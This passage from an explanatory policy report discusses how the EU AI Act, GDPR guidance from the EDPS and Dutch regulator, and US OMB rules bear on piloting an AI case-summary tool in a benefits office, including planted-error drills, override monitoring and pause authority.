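The rules for the pilot depend on whether it uses real cases. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore covers a limited live pilot of an unreleased tool but normally not a simulation pilot, although data protection law still applies to the claimants' files used in the simulation.

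Article 60, in the version adopted in 2024, lets providers test many high-risk systems on real cases before release if the supervisory authority approves their plan. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions must be reversible or possible to disregard. The plan must describe the test's objectives, methods, population, duration and monitoring. The objectives may include measuring the detection rate, but this isn't required. An office that starts a live pilot with a tool already on the market counts as using it, so its duties come mainly from Article 26.

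Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

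Systems already in use before the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin have a grace period, but those intended for public authorities have a final deadline. The 2024 text set that deadline at 2 August 2030, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart from a privacy think tank, lists it separately. An office that deploys a tool now could therefore use it for years before the high-risk duties apply, which would make its own decision rule more important in the meantime.

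### What data protection authorities recommend

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people and are based solely on automated processing. An organisation can't avoid this restriction by adding a person who merely approves the output. Guidance drafted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore covers what makes human intervention "meaningful". If nearly all caseworkers in a pilot accepted summaries without opening the file, that would be evidence that the office's human review was only a formality.

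The EDPS reaches a related conclusion in its 2025 paper. It proposes that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions on its own and design oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

The EDPS's 2026 checklist is more specific about measurement. The EDPS lists the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as example performance indicators for oversight, and wants organisations to review them periodically and report them to management. It also recommends running usability tests with representative operators, measuring operators' average reaction time, and recording how accurately and quickly they respond whenever an organisation injects simulated anomalies.

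The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance. It sets no minimum detection rate, so an institution could measure a rate of 20%, report it to management and still tick the box. The benefits office isn't an EU institution, but it can use the indicators and add its own limits.

The EDPS also warns against using people to compensate for a poor system. If a system needs frequent intervention to work properly, the organisation shouldn't put it into use until it has fixed the underlying problem. This suggests that the decision rule should also limit the tool's own error rate. A tool that is wrong in 30% of summaries should fail after the silent trial, even if the caseworkers could catch 90% of its errors.

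In the Dutch draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens addresses the same issue with questions rather than scores. It asks whether the people who review an algorithm's outputs know how often it makes mistakes, can recognise a probable mistake and can reject it without suffering consequences. The draft also cites an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train assessors not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. An office could comply with that ruling without measuring whether the training worked.

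The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after companies, organisations and experts had commented on the draft, according to a Dutch government news item, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the guidance includes continuing monitoring, including of override rates. The guidance helps organisations apply the GDPR, but it doesn't add a legal duty to plant errors in pilot tests or reach a particular detection rate.

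### US federal rules

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 (April 2025) sets special requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before use in a way that reflects the results they expect in practice, assess the systems' impact, train their operators and monitor the systems once they are in use.

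A pilot like the benefits office's could meet the testing requirement, but an accuracy test in realistic conditions probably could too. The memo doesn't require planted errors or a minimum detection rate. It covers only federal agencies, while state and local offices administer many American benefits under their own rules. The memo replaced one that was only about a year old, so an agency should check that it is still current before designing a pilot around it.

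### Checks that continue after deployment

Airports have long tested their security screeners during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it pass, a message shows whether they caught or missed the artificial threat. The software records the result, so supervisors can follow the detection rate over time and arrange more training. Screeners also see threats more often this way, which may help keep them alert.

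This is comparatively safe because the planted threat exists only on the screen, the software records its location, and the screener is told about it within seconds, while the bag is still there. But the detection rate for projected images may differ from the rate for real threats, because screeners may learn to recognise the pictures or notice that an inserted object doesn't quite fit the bag. The software also can't test whether staff properly search a bag they have flagged.

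The benefits office could build a similar check, with the same safeguards as for planted errors in a live pilot. Reliance drills follow the same principle. If each of the 28 caseworkers receives one planted error a month, about one summary in 200 will contain a planted error, and the office will collect 84 results in three months, slightly more than in the pilot.

The office also needs a rule for acting on the results. Suppose it investigates whenever caseworkers catch fewer than half of the planted errors in a quarter. If their true detection rate stays at 60%, the office will get a false alarm in about one quarter in twenty. If the rate falls to 40%, the office will notice in the first quarter about nine times out of ten, again allowing for clustering within caseworkers.

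To find the tool's own errors, the office still has to compare some accepted summaries with their files. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate for decision logs. If the tool is wrong in 2% of about 5,600 monthly summaries and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, a 10% sample of the accepted summaries would contain four or five missed errors. That is too few to estimate a precise monthly rate, but the office can correct each error for the claimant and use them to choose what kinds of error to plant next.

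Override counts are easier to collect but hard to interpret. DLA Piper notes that almost no overrides may mean that a system works very well or that people rely on it too much. A high rate may point to a badly calibrated system, an unsuitable task, poor training or a confusing screen. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation and suggests also tracking complaints and objections. Successful appeals are useful evidence because someone outside the office found the mistake, but they leave out claimants who never appeal.

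The EDPS recommends periodically testing how operators decide without the system, which could reveal a loss of skill. It also wants organisations to reassess their oversight when they update the system, because earlier training may no longer apply. After a major update, the benefits office should therefore repeat a small simulation pilot with errors typical of the new version. Its contract should require the supplier to announce updates in time for this and describe what has changed.

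The contract should also state who can pause the system and how quickly, which DLA Piper advises buyers to settle in advance. The EDPS would give operators the authority to stop a system when they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal. In the benefits office, a caseworker who finds the same wrong income in three summaries in one morning could switch the summaries off for everyone, and her colleagues would work from the files until someone had found the cause. The office has to keep enough staff and time available to work from the files, or caseworkers will be afraid to switch the summaries off.
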